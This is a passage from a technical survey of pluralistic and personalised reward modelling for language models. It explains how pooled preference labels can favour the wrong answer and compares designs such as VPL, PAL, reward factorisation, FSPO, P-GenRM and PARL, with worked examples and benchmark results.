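B wins, although 60% of people prefer A to B. Siththaranjan and colleagues also count each answer as winning half its comparisons against itself, which changes the scores but not the order. Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to these shares gives scores of about 0 for A, 0.3 for B and −1.2 for C. The reward model therefore predicts that B beats A 58% of the time, although the true figure is 40%. B scores higher than A because it beats C every time. The fitted model predicts 67% of these labels correctly, whereas choosing the majority's preference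 for each pair would predict 73% correctly.

B may still be the better answer to give everyone. Nobody ranks it last, while 40 people rank A last. If those 40 strongly dislike A and the other 60 only slightly prefer it, B serves people better on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an opposite example. A chatbot advises high-school students on college admissions, and most of its users come from well-off families. These users slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for poorer students. The pooled model learns to leave it out, so most users have a little less to read, but the others may lose their chance of affording college.

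The labels in both examples record which answer people preferred, but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the answers' average value to people from such comparisons, even with unlimited labels. They also show that the pooled model will normally rank the answers by average value if people's departures from the average are like random noise, with the same spread for every answer.

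The Borda result assumes unlimited labels, a reward model flexible enough to give any answer any score, and data in which every pair of answers is equally likely to appear. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, relax the last assumption and show that the ranking then depends on how often each answer appears. A developer can therefore change which answer wins by sampling answers differently, even if nobody's preferences change. In the electric-car example, their formula makes A the winner if C is less than a fifth of the sampled answers. They also analysed 1,519 questions from Pew opinion surveys, treating the response options as competing answers. Changing how often each option appeared could change the ranking for 306 questions and the top option for 136.

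The Borda count can also reward dishonest labels. If the 60 people who like A claimed to prefer C to B, the scores would become 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.5 for C, so A would win.

### When one model cannot serve every group

Chakraborty and colleagues present the loss from pooling as an impossibility result. They compare a policy model trained on the pooled reward with one trained for a single group, and prove that the group loses at least a certain amount from pooling. This minimum loss rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive and falls as its share of the labels grows. The proof assumes fixed groups, a reward that is a weighted sum of bounded features, and the usual penalty for moving away from the original model. Under these assumptions, a distinctive group can't get its ideal policy from pooled training, but the loss could be too small to notice.

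As a remedy, they propose learning a reward model for each group, then training one policy model to raise the score of whichever group is currently worst off. They tried this with GPT-2 on film reviews, where 80% of the simulated labels favoured positive text and 20% favoured short text. Ordinary pooled training produced positive text that was too long, while their method produced text that was both positive and short. This is a rather easy case because one text can satisfy both preferences, whereas a single answer about electric cars can't be all prose, as Ruth prefers, and all bullets, as Karl prefers.

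Shirali and colleagues object to this rule because it requires comparing different people's scores. Each person's scores have an arbitrary zero, so adding 10 to all of Ruth's could make Karl the worst-off user instead of her. Averaging avoids this problem because the extra 10 raises every answer's average by the same amount. They prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of people's scores ranks the answers the same way for every set of scores that fits the choices.

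Pooled training doesn't reliably maximise the average either. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how far it can fall short. The paper gives each answer a value between 0 and 1 for each user and assumes that users choose by the Bradley-Terry formula, where β sets how sharply choices follow values. At β = 5, someone picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 more than 99% of the time. A method's distortion is the best achievable average value divided by the average value the method achieves, in the population where this ratio is largest.

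If each user supplies a single comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about β/2. At β = 5, for any method there is a population in which it achieves only about 40% of the best average. For large β, the worst-case distortion of standard RLHF is at least about twice the β/2 bound, and it can grow exponentially with β when developers limit how far the policy model may move from the original. Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee. It looks for a policy that no other policy beats in a head-to-head vote, and would choose A in the three-answer example. These are worst-case results, and they don't measure how much an ordinary population of users loses from pooling.

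### When differences between users help learning

If developers know who gave each label, differences between users can make learning easier. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, studies reward models in which all users share a set of answer features, φ, but each user u has personal weights, λ:

$$r(x, A, u) = \lambda_u \cdot \phi(x, A)$$

The system has to learn both the features and the weights. In each round, a user sees some answers to a prompt and picks one, and the system refits its reward model. Kang measures regret, which is the user's true score for their best answer minus their true score for the answer the system ranks first.

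Kang's main result is that total regret can stay below a fixed limit, however long the system runs, if and only if the users are diverse enough. Their weights must cover every direction in which a mistake about the features could change some user's best answer. Suppose every user who wants to read about the environment also wants prose, to the same degree. You can't tell from their labels whether a feature captures the subject or the format. A user who wanted to read about the environment in bullet points would help to separate the two. Until such a user arrives, confusing them changes nobody's best answer, so the condition doesn't cover that mistake.

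Kang proves that, when users are not diverse enough, total regret must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds for a broad class of learning methods. Logarithmic growth is slow enough that regret per question can still fall towards zero. A system therefore needs diverse users to learn at the fastest rate, but it may still learn people's best answers without them.

The proof assumes a fixed, finite set of users whom the system can identify. It also assumes that each user's best answer beats the next best by at least a fixed margin on practically every prompt, which rules out near-ties. Kang claims that diversity is also necessary and sufficient for fast learning from a fixed dataset, but diversity is not among the stated assumptions of the theorem for that case, so it is unclear what the condition adds.

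Kang tested the main result on one simulated population of ten users, which met the condition. Regret soon levelled off, but the run lasted 400,000 rounds, about 40,000 per user. By comparison, Ryan and colleagues often had only 5 to 15 labelled pairs per person.

### Alternatives to personalising

Developers could treat disagreement between annotators as error. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) describes standard RLHF this way. Treating disagreement as error works well when annotators have made mistakes. If each of five annotators independently has a 10% chance of picking the wrong answer, their majority vote is right 99% of the time. But if 60% of people truly prefer A and 40% prefer B, hiring more annotators only makes the majority label more likely to be A.

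Developers can also accept that people differ and build one policy model for the average user. Shirali and colleagues think this makes sense when the system can't tell which type of user it is serving, or when a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. But they prove that developers can't use anonymous labels to learn how answers rank by average score.

If one person of each type labels every pair, the unanimous labels alone are enough to recover the average score gap. Suppose Ruth's score for A is 3 higher than her score for B, and Karl's is 1 lower. The probability that both choose A is σ(3) × σ(−1), or 0.256, and the probability that both choose B is 0.035. The first is 7.4 times the second, and the natural logarithm of 7.4 is 2, which is the sum of the two score gaps. Halving this gives the average gap, 1.

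Shirali and colleagues tested the method on simulated users who preferred long, short or medium-length text. The resulting reward model agreed with the true average on 93.9% of pairs, compared with 89.6% for ordinary pooling. However, the method wastes data, and they prove that with more than three types of user, any method that trains the policy model directly on such labels must ignore every disputed pair to guarantee finding the best policy for the average.

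They suggest a more practical method of training a personalised reward model for each type of user, averaging the models' scores and relabelling the data using the averages. Personalised reward models may therefore be useful even to a developer who wants a chatbot that treats everyone alike.

*Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) proposes looking for policies that can't be improved for one group without making another worse off. In the two-answer case, always giving A and always giving B both pass this test, so the developer still has to choose between them.

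A developer can also keep several reward models instead of choosing one. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, give each reward model in a set a weight. They call the set pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the models that prefer A equals the share of annotators who prefer A. For the electric-car pair, one model that prefers A with weight 0.6 and another that prefers B with weight 0.4 would meet this condition. The developer then trains a separate policy model with each reward model. The chatbot can show users answers from several of these policy models, pick one to suit the user, or pick one at random according to the weights.

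Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of reward models needed grows only in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the average squared error in the shares, so a fairly small set is enough. Developers can also drop models that disagree with nearly everyone without losing much accuracy. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, so they add models one at a time, training each to correct the remaining error. The resulting sets matched annotators' splits better than the best possible single reward model could. The researchers also see a small set as a safeguard, because a model tailored to each individual might reinforce that person's biases.

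The method doesn't need annotators' identities, but their absence limits what it can learn. Suppose half of all users want an answer about cars to cover the environment and the other half want performance, while half want an answer about tax in prose and the other half want bullets. A set with one model that favours the environment and prose and another that favours performance and bullets matches both splits. So does a set that pairs the environment with bullets and performance with prose, but only the first set contains a model that suits Ruth. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that no one can identify the true groups from anonymous labels, and they don't try to.

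A few labels from Ruth could help. Kalra and colleagues use anonymous labels to find the main directions in which preferences vary, then use a few comparisons from a new user to weight those directions for that person. This is consistent with the impossibility results, because the new user's labels supply the missing information. They assume that preferences are roughly a weighted sum of those directions, and they tested the method only on simulated control tasks such as driving, so it may not carry over to language models.

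### Telling disagreement from error

A 60:40 split between answers A and B can arise in two ways. Of 100 people, 60 may firmly prefer A and 40 firmly prefer B, or all 100 may be nearly indifferent and each pick A 60% of the time. A pooled reward model learns the same score gap of 0.41 in both cases. Personalisation could help a great deal in the first case and not at all in the second.

Asking the same people twice would distinguish the two, provided they don't simply remember their first answer.

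| | Firm disagreement | Near-indifference |
|---|---|---|
| Share of labels for A | 60% | 60% |
| Chance that one person picks A both times | 60% | 36% |
| Chance that one person gives the same label both times | 100% | 52% |

Shirali and colleagues turn this into an estimate of how much people differ. They take the chance that one person picks A twice and subtract the square of A's overall share. This gives 0.6 − 0.36 = 0.24 for firm disagreement and 0.36 − 0.36 = 0 for near-indifference. Developers don't have to repeat every question to use this estimate. They can train a model on pairs of labels that the same person gave to different prompts, then use it to predict how that person would judge the same pair of answers twice. They only need to record that the two labels came from one person. The researchers prove that no standard estimation method can reliably measure how much people differ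 without that link.

Anonymous labels can at least show that something is missing. Siththaranjan and colleagues built a reward model that gives each answer a range of scores instead of one. They trained it on Anthropic data in which half the labels recorded which answer was more helpful and the other half which was less harmful. The answers explained 89% of the variation in scores with the helpfulness labels alone and 77% with the harmlessness labels alone, but only 53% with both. A low figure is a useful warning, but random error also lowers it, so it can't distinguish disagreement from carelessness.

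Even repeated labels show only whether a person's choice is stable. If Karl believes an inflated range figure because he likes the make of car, he will probably choose the same false answer twice, and it will look like a firm preference. A changed label can be sincere, as when Balepur and colleagues' participant had a new reader in mind. To tell these cases apart, developers would need to check the answers' facts independently and record what each person wanted the answer for.

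## How personalised reward models are built

Every personalised reward model uses information about the person, u, as an input to the score r(x, A, u). Designs differ in what u contains and in how much of the model people share. Sharing matters because a reward model normally learns from thousands of labels, and Ruth is unlikely to supply more than a few dozen.

### One model per user

A developer could train a separate reward model on each person's labels. One person's taste would then never affect another person's scores, but each model would have to learn even widely shared preferences, such as the dislike of answers that ignore the question, from one person's labels alone.

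A reward model usually needs thousands of labels, according to *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025). Their method, which shares most of the model between users, matched a baseline of one model per user with about a twenty-fifth of the labels. A separate model would learn very little from the 5 to 15 pairs per person that Ryan and colleagues often had.

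Storage is also a problem. The reward model in Shenfeld and colleagues' main experiments had 0.5 billion parameters, which take up about a gigabyte at two bytes each. Storing a separate model for each of a million users would take about a million gigabytes. A new user would also get no personalisation until she had labelled enough pairs to train a model.

### A learned vector for each person

Developers can replace separate reward models with a single one that takes a short list of numbers, called a vector, as an extra input. In the simplest version, each account has a stored vector, and training adjusts the vectors along with the model. A new account has a default vector until the developers fit one for it.

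Variational preference learning (VPL) avoids this by calculating the vector from the person's labels (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024, *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*). Suppose Ruth has labelled four pairs of answers. A language model turns each answer and its prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's content. A small network combines the two embeddings in each pair, and a further layer merges the results for all four pairs. Together these parts form the encoder.

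The encoder outputs a bell curve for each dimension of Ruth's vector. The curve's centre is the best estimate, and its width shows how uncertain that estimate is. To score a new answer, the system draws a vector z from these curves, joins it to the answer's embedding and passes both through another small network, which returns r(x, A, z).

The encoder and the reward model train together. If Ruth chose A over B, the loss for that label is

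$$-\ln \sigma\big(r(x,A,z) - r(x,B,z)\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid \text{Ruth's other labels}) \,\|\, p(z)\big)$$

The logarithm is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. The KL term measures the distance between q, the range of vectors that the encoder produced for Ruth, and p, the range the system assumes for someone it knows nothing about. This term keeps q close to p unless Ruth's labels give a good reason to move it. For larger datasets, Poddar and colleagues repeated each label four or eight times, each time with a different sample of the same person's other labels. They found this essential for training a good encoder.

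All users share the encoder and the reward model. A new user answers between two and eight questions from a fixed list, and the encoder produces her vector from those answers without further training. It doesn't use her name or account. If Ruth and her sister choose the same answers, they get the same vector, even if they disagree about the damage around the mines. Their vectors could differ only if they were asked a question that touched on that disagreement.

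Some questions are therefore much more informative than others. Because VPL tracks its uncertainty, it can pick the questions whose answers should narrow the range of vectors most. In simulated control tasks, choosing questions this way achieved the same performance with half as many questions. The researchers suggest that the method could also work for language models, but did not test this.

Different people's scores aren't comparable, which makes it harder to train one policy model for all of them. Poddar and colleagues replace each score with the average probability that the person would prefer that answer to the others in the data. This is a Borda score calculated for one person, and it lies between 0 and 1. Using it makes training easier, but it still doesn't measure how much an answer matters to someone.

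It is unclear whether eight questions would be enough for real people. In the experiments with general chatbot answers, the labels came from two or four artificial users, each of whom judged answers by a single quality such as helpfulness or honesty. Two well-chosen labels could in principle be enough to distinguish four such users, but Ruth and Karl differ in more ways than these users do.

### Prototypes and shared reward functions

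In VPL, a network can combine the person's vector with the answer in almost any way. Other designs combine them with a simple formula, so they only need to estimate a few numbers from a new user's labels.

Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, borrow the ideal point model from psychology. The system places answers as points in a space and gives each person an ideal point. The person should prefer whichever answer is closer to it. PAL doesn't learn each ideal point from scratch, but builds it from K prototypes that all users share:

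$$a_u = w_{u,1}\,p_1 + \dots + w_{u,K}\,p_K, \qquad w_{u,k} \ge 0, \qquad w_{u,1} + \dots + w_{u,K} = 1$$

Here a is the person's ideal point, the p's are the prototypes and the w's are the person's weights. Training uses everyone's labels to fit the prototypes, the positions of the answers and each person's weights. For a new user, the system fits only the K weights. If that user has given no labels, it can use the average of the existing users' weights.

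More prototypes can describe more kinds of people, but a new user must then label more pairs. When Chen and colleagues had too few labels per person, allowing for different tastes made the predictions worse. They also point out that the training data must contain real disagreement. In one large dataset of image comparisons, people agreed on 94% of the 12,487 pairs that more than one person had labelled. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the annotators' detailed instructions, which make everyone judge by the same standard.

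PAL takes little compute to train because it leaves the language model that produces the embeddings unchanged and adds only a small network. A typical experiment took under two hours on consumer graphics cards.

Reward factorisation, the method that Shenfeld and colleagues compared with one model per user, drops the prototypes and writes the score as a weighted sum of J shared reward functions:

$$r(x,A,u) = \lambda_{u,1}\,\phi_1(x,A) + \dots + \lambda_{u,J}\,\phi_J(x,A)$$

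This is the formula from Kang's theory of diverse users, written out term by term, with φ for the shared functions and λ for the person's weights. The table gives invented values for the two electric-car answers. A is the narrative about the environment, and B is the bulleted list about performance.

| Shared reward function | Value for A | Value for B | Ruth's weight | Karl's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
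| Covers the environment | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| Covers performance | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Prose rather than bullets | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.6 |

Ruth's score for A is 1.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.77. Her score for B is 0.30 + 0.18 − 0.25 = 0.23. The gap is 1.54, so the model predicts that she prefers A with probability σ(1.54), or 0.82. Karl's scores are 0.09 + 0.12 − 0.48 = −0.27 for A and 0.02 + 1.08 + 0.30 = 1.40 for B, so the predicted probability that he prefers A is 0.16.

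The same weights apply when Ruth and Karl ask how to file a tax return. Neither answer will mention cars, so only the third function matters. If one answer is in prose and the other in bullets, and the function's values for them are again 0.8 and −0.5, the model predicts a 0.66 probability that Ruth prefers the prose answer and a 0.31 probability that Karl does. A single label on the electric-car pair would not have been enough to make these predictions.

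Developers can learn the functions from preference data instead of choosing them in advance. Shenfeld and colleagues arrange the labels in a grid with a row for each person and a column for each pair of answers. They use singular value decomposition to find a small number of patterns that explain most of the grid. They then use these patterns as the starting point for training a network to produce the φ values, adjusting the weights at the same time. Starting from random values gave much less stable results.

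The grid needs many people to label the same pairs, and few datasets have this overlap. PRISM, which records about 1,500 people's preferences between chatbot answers, does not. The researchers therefore added labels from language models simulating users until each prompt had 50 labels.

The learned functions also have no names. Shenfeld and colleagues used GPT-4 to suggest names, such as "Informal vs. Formal", from the answers that scored highest and lowest on each function. These names are only approximate, because different sets of functions can give identical scores. For example, the scores stay the same if every function φ is doubled and every weight λ is halved, or if the functions are mixed together and the weights change to match. The researchers penalise large weights, which mainly keeps training stable.

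For a new user, the system has to learn only the weights on the shared functions. It fits them by ordinary logistic regression, which has a single best solution, and needs 10 to 20 answers from her. After each answer, it asks her to compare the pair of responses for which its prediction is least certain. With 15 questions chosen this way, it predicted preferences as well as with more than 40 random ones. With 40 labels per person, using more than about six shared functions brought little benefit.

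One version of PAL scores answers in much the same way as reward factorisation. The ideal point changes with the prompt, and the score is the product of the answer's vector and the ideal point. Multiplying this out gives a weighted sum of K scores, one for each prototype. But PAL's weights cannot be negative and must add up to one, so it would need a prototype that favours bullets to represent Karl's dislike of prose, which has a weight of −0.6 in the table.

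### Past choices in the prompt

A developer can also give the reward model the person's earlier choices directly, instead of using the vector or the weights. Language models can often learn a pattern from a few examples in the prompt, and training can make them better at it.

Group Preference Optimization (GPO) was an early method of this kind. It attaches a separate preference module to a language model, according to Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) in *P-GenRM*. The module takes a few labelled examples from a group of people and predicts what else that group would prefer. Its developers trained it on many groups so that it could adapt to a new one without further training. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) note in *FSPO* that GPO worked well on survey-style multiple-choice questions, but nobody had tested it on open-ended answers.

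FSPO, short for few-shot preference optimisation, applies the idea to individuals and full answers. In each training step, the software picks a user and puts a few of that user's labelled pairs in the prompt, along with another of their pairs whose label is hidden. The model predicts the hidden label, and training adjusts its weights to make the right choice more likely. Training on many users teaches the model to infer a person's taste from a handful of choices, a process called meta-learning. To adapt the model to Ruth, a new user, the developer puts her labelled pairs in the prompt and changes no weights.

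FSPO uses the same model to write answers (the policy model) and to score them (the reward model). To score an answer, FSPO divides the trained model's probability of writing it by the original model's, takes the natural logarithm, and multiplies by a constant. Suppose that, with Ruth's choices in the prompt, the trained model is four times as likely as the original to write A and half as likely to write B. With a constant of 1, the scores are ln 4 = 1.39 for A and ln 0.5 = −0.69 for B.

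Singh and colleagues point out that N labels can distinguish at most 2ᴺ kinds of user. Five labels can distinguish up to 32 kinds and 15 up to 32,768, if every label adds new information. In practice, labels overlap. If Ruth chooses prose in five pairs that differ only in format, the last four labels add little information.

This method needs labels from many users, so the researchers generated more than a million labels from simulated users. If a simulated user's description was too vague to determine which answer that user would prefer, a language model added detail until the preference was clear. This made the labels consistent, perhaps more consistent than real people's labels.

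FSPO has an optional step in which the model writes a description of the user from the labelled pairs, then uses it along with the pairs. Training makes the model more likely to write descriptions close in meaning to the one used to simulate the user.

### Written profiles

SynthesizeMe, a method from Ryan and colleagues, relies much more on such descriptions. A language model suggests reasons for a person's choices and combines them into a written persona. For example, it might write that Ruth likes flowing explanations and cares about how products affect the environment. The software also selects her most informative past choices and puts them in the reward model's prompt with the persona.

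All users share the same model weights, and only the text in the prompt differs. Adding a new user requires a few labelled pairs but no further training. The persona can also reflect general knowledge that a vector fitted to the same few labels would lack. For example, it may reflect that people who worry about mining often ask about recycling too.

This knowledge can also lead to stereotypes and wrong guesses. When a label has two possible explanations, the persona may include one of them as fact, and the reward model will then apply it to later questions. VPL can at least represent uncertainty.

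SynthesizeMe writes the persona without extra training for the task, so the text may sound like Ruth but omit the details that best predict her choices. PLUS (Preference Learning Using Summarization) trains the summariser and the reward model together. The summariser writes a short text about the person, and the reward model uses it to predict which of two answers the person chose. Training teaches the summariser to write texts that lead to correct predictions and the reward model to use those texts better. A fact such as "Ruth lives near the coast" should disappear from her summary if it never helps to predict a choice.

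Training the summariser and the reward model together could produce summaries that improve the reward model's predictions but describe Ruth inaccurately. If the phrase "environmental activist" improves predictions for people who like long answers, the summariser could learn to use it for them even if they aren't activists.

### Rubrics for each person and question

Zhang, Lin and colleagues object that SynthesizeMe gives each person one fixed persona, although the same person may want short answers while driving and expressive ones in casual conversation. Their reward model, P-GenRM, generates a new analysis of the person for each question.

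It receives the current question, two candidate answers and three of the person's past choices, plus any preferences the person has stated. It then writes a persona that fits the situation, a rubric with a weight for each criterion, and a score for each answer. The researchers give an example of one user who asked for music recommendations and, separately, whether people are responsible for their immoral actions. The rubrics gave these weights out of 100:

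| Criterion | Music | Moral responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, with specific detail or depth | 30 | 30 |
| Accuracy | 20 | 25 |
| Clear writing | 15 | 20 |
| Creativity | 10 | – |
| Variety of ideas | 10 | – |
| Philosophical engagement and openness | – | 15 |
| Values | 10 | 5 |
| Safety | 5 | 5 |

According to the analysis for the moral question, this user gives values more weight on ethical topics, but the values criterion has half the weight in this rubric that it has in the one for music. This may be partly because openness counted under values for music and under another criterion here. A reader can still notice the mismatch and ask about it, which would be impossible with a vector.

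Zhang and colleagues trained P-GenRM in three stages. They first had OpenAI's o3 write analyses of this kind and fine-tuned a smaller model on the ones that passed a filter. They then used reinforcement learning, giving the model 1 point for scoring the person's chosen answer higher than the other answer and up to 0.5 points for how well its analysis covered the person's stated preferences, as judged by another language model. If someone had stated no preferences, a model inferred some from their choices. In the last stage, they gradually added harder pairs of answers and rewarded the model only for choosing correctly.

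When in use, P-GenRM can also draw on similar users' histories. The researchers turn the analysis written for each person into an embedding and group the embeddings around 50 prototypes, which they adjust using the labels. To score an answer for Ruth, P-GenRM writes several analyses from her history and averages their scores. It then finds the users most like her in her prototype's group, scores the answer from each of their histories and averages those scores too. The final score is the sum of the two averages.

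Similar users' preferences can therefore outweigh Ruth's own. Suppose eight analyses based on her choices give A an average of 7.5 and B an average of 6.5, while the histories of four similar users give averages of 6 for A and 8 for B. The totals are 13.5 for A and 14.5 for B, so P-GenRM ranks B higher. The neighbours' average counts as much as Ruth's, however many neighbours there are. This should help if her three choices misrepresent her taste, but it will hurt if her taste is unusual for her group. Zhang and colleagues found that adding eight neighbours to sixteen analyses of the person's own history improved accuracy, but adding sixteen made it worse than adding none.

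P-GenRM still depends on preference labels, while preference-aware rubric learning (PARL) uses texts that the person wrote in the past. In *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation*, Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried PARL on product reviews, Reddit posts and news headlines.

A language model receives up to ten of a person's recent texts, and the task each was written for, and generates pass-or-fail criteria for new texts. The software tests each criterion on the person's texts and, at the strictest setting, drops it if any of those texts fails. A new text's score is the share of the remaining criteria it meets.

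These steps alone could produce criteria such as "is written in clear English", which almost any text would pass. PARL therefore trains the rubric writer by reinforcement learning to separate the person's own text from imitations by language models. Its reward includes the product

$$\prod_{\text{imitations}} \sigma\big(20\,(S_{\text{own}} - S_{\text{imitation}})\big)$$

where S is the score under the rubric. If the person's own text scores 0.9 and two imitations score 0.8 and 0.7, the product is σ(2) × σ(4), or about 0.86. If all three score 0.9, it is 0.25. When the researchers rewarded the rubric writer only for giving the person's own text a high score, every own review passed, but so did every review written without any information about the person.

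In the main test, on product reviews, 93.1% of people's own reviews met all their criteria, compared with 90.5% of reviews from the best imitator and 27.2% of reviews from a model given no information about the person. PARL can thus easily distinguish a person's writing from generic text, but the margin between people's own reviews and the best imitations was only 2.6 percentage points. The margin was 7.8 points for Reddit posts and 1.8 for headlines. The best imitations came from methods that the rubric writer had also trained against, so new kinds of imitation might be harder to detect.

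Qiu and colleagues also varied the number of past reviews:

| Past reviews per person | Margin over the best imitation (percentage points) | People who got at least one valid criterion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.8 | 81.1% |
| 2 | −0.7 | 91.3% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 96.7% |
| 8 | 1.9 | 99.1% |
| 10 | 2.6 | 99.3% |

PARL could reliably tell people's own reviews from the best imitations only with eight or ten reviews. With five, the margin was too small to be statistically significant, and with two, it wasn't positive.

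Even a reliable rubric of this kind describes how a person writes, which can differ from what they want to read. Ruth may write two-line reviews full of jokes, yet want a long, serious answer about battery mining. PARL's results are good evidence that unlabelled texts contain information about a person, but they don't test whether the rubrics pick the answers the person would prefer.

### Choosing between the designs

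| Design | What it needs from a new user | Extra cost for each person | Can the user read and correct it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model per user | Usually thousands of labels | Training and storing a model | No |
| VPL | 2 to 8 labels in its experiments | One run of the encoder | No |
| PAL, reward factorisation | 10 to 20 labels for factorisation; more for PAL as prototypes increase | Fitting a few weights | Partly, if the functions have names |
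| GPO, FSPO | A few labels | A longer input for every score | The labels, and FSPO's optional description |
| SynthesizeMe, PLUS | A few labels, often 5 to 15 for SynthesizeMe | Writing a profile, and a longer prompt | Yes |
| P-GenRM | 3 labels | Writing an analysis for every comparison | Yes, except for the similar users |
| PARL | No labels, but about 8 past texts | Writing a rubric, then checking each criterion | Yes |

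The numbers of labels are not directly comparable, because the researchers tested on different people and tasks. VPL needed the fewest in experiments with very simple artificial users. P-GenRM's figure comes from real votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two unnamed models. Its accuracy there was about 60% with one past choice, 65% with two and 73% with three, and a fourth made no difference. In Shenfeld and colleagues' comparison on simulated users, VPL also did not improve between 10 and 20 labels, but reward factorisation did.

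Most of what a company knows about Ruth, such as her searches, the articles she opened and the charging cable she bought, contains no preference labels. VPL, PAL, reward factorisation, GPO and FSPO all learn about a person from labels, so a developer would first have to turn her history into labels. Any wrong guess about her would then become part of her vector or weights, where nobody could see it.

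A language model can write a profile or a rubric from almost any text, so these designs suit unlabelled histories better. But SynthesizeMe and P-GenRM still start from labelled pairs, and PARL's experiments used only people's own writing. Searches and purchases would be harder to use because they give less evidence of what makes an answer good.

The total computing time depends on how often the developer uses the reward model, which may have to score millions of answers during the training of a policy model. VPL, PAL and reward factorisation return a number directly, whereas P-GenRM has to write out its reasoning, which Zhang and colleagues list as a limitation. On the full Chatbot Arena test set, P-GenRM took 14 minutes with one analysis per comparison and 23 minutes with sixteen analyses and eight similar users. The increase was this small because the analyses ran in parallel and the model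 had to process each long prompt only once.

Designs that store a written profile are easier to correct when they are wrong about someone. Ruth could read "owns an electric car" in her profile and delete it. With VPL, she could only label more pairs and hope that her vector moved in the right direction. Reward factorisation is in between. A developer could offer a slider for "informal or formal", but it would be only as accurate as the name GPT-4 gave the function.

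Editing a profile may not change the scores. The reward model may ignore the edited sentence, or infer the same thing from the purchases and past choices still in the prompt. A developer who offers this control should check that deleting a statement changes the scores of answers that depend on it. For Ruth, the developer would compare the scores of an answer that assumes she owns an electric car and one that doesn't, before and after the deletion.

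## Accuracy on pairs labelled by simulated users and by real annotators

A personalised reward model is worth the extra effort only if it predicts people's choices better than a pooled one. Researchers usually test this by comparing the two models' pairwise accuracy, often on simulated users because few datasets contain more than a handful of labels from the same person.

### Users made from reward models and preference groups

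A simulated user is a rule for choosing between answers. Researchers can apply the rule to as many pairs as they like, and it always gives the same choice for the same pair. They can also decide in advance how much the simulated users will disagree with each other.

*PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2025) builds simulated users from ten existing reward models. Each user's score for an answer is a weighted average of the ten models' scores. For example, if a user gives one model a weight of 0.7 and another 0.3, and those models score an answer 2 and 1, the user's score is 1.7. The weights are random, and one setting controls how much users disagree. A low setting puts nearly all of each user's weight on a single model, so users fall into ten tight clusters. Raising it makes users' weights more similar, until they mostly agree.

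The choice of answers matters as well. Many preference datasets pair a good answer with an obviously worse one, and almost everyone picks the good one. Zollo and colleagues instead had eight strong models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, answer each of 10,402 open-ended prompts. When 1,000 simulated users voted for the best of the eight answers, one answer won a majority on only about half of the prompts. The simulated users agreed more on prompts that began with "who", "when" or "where" than on prompts with words such as "imagine" or "poem". The researchers also tried the common alternative of asking a model to judge on behalf of 1,000 written personas. The personas disagreed far less, with one answer winning a majority on nearly 90% of prompts.

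The simulated users' answers to opinion-survey questions also matched the spread of opinion in the US fairly well, scoring 0.839 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. But a population can have a realistic spread of opinions even if none of its members resembles a real person, and Zollo and colleagues don't claim that their simulated users resemble real individuals. They measured how well chatbots pleased these users rather than pairwise accuracy. Other researchers have since used the data to test reward models.

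In *CoPL*, Choi, Cho and colleagues (2025) tested a harder case in which each simulated user supplies only 8 or 16 labels. They divided 10,000 users into equal groups, each judging answers by one quality. The two-group version uses helpfulness and honesty, and the four-group version adds instruction-following and truthfulness.

Their method, CoPL, builds a network that links each user to the answers they chose and rejected. Two users who never labelled the same pair can then share information through a third user who overlaps with both. A new user gets a weighted average of existing users' vectors, with more weight on users whose predicted choices match the new user's labels. These are the results with a small language model, Gemma 2B, on pairs of answers that were not in the training data:

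| | Two groups, 8 labels each | Four groups, 16 labels each |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled model, users seen in training | 61.8% | 56.2% |
| CoPL, users seen in training | 63.8% | 62.6% |
| Pooled model, new users | 62.8% | 55.7% |
| CoPL, new users | 63.9% | 61.6% |

CoPL did about as well for new users as for those seen in training. With two groups, it was 1 or 2 percentage points more accurate than the pooled model, and with four groups it was 6 points more accurate. VPL and PAL, which learn a few numbers for each person, stayed within 2 points of the pooled model for users seen in training.

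Choi and colleagues also trained a separate reward model for each group, using every label and the true group memberships. It scored only 64.5% for two groups and 61.5% for four, so CoPL had already gained most of the accuracy that knowing the groups could provide. The remaining errors came from scoring the text of the answers. The network alone predicted known users' choices between known answers with 85% to 90% accuracy, but the reward model's accuracy on new text was about 63%. The researchers suspect that their language model was too small to detect subtle differences between answers.

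### People judging for a written persona

*PersonaFeedback* (Tao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used human evaluators to label answers for fictional users. Nine evaluators read a persona describing details such as occupation, personality and habits, and chose the answer that suited it best and was most helpful. The benchmark has 200 personas and 8,298 pairs of answers. A model receives the persona, the question and two answers, and must pick the answer the evaluators preferred. It needs no earlier labels, so the benchmark tests whether the model can apply a description of someone, not whether it can infer one.

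Easy pairs set the evaluators' choice against an answer that is generic or doesn't fit the persona. Medium and hard pairs contain two answers of similar quality. The evaluators mostly agreed on the medium ones and agreed only moderately on the hard ones. These are results for questions that the researchers generated for a particular persona:

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, a general chat model | 90.6% | 76.5% | 69.1% |
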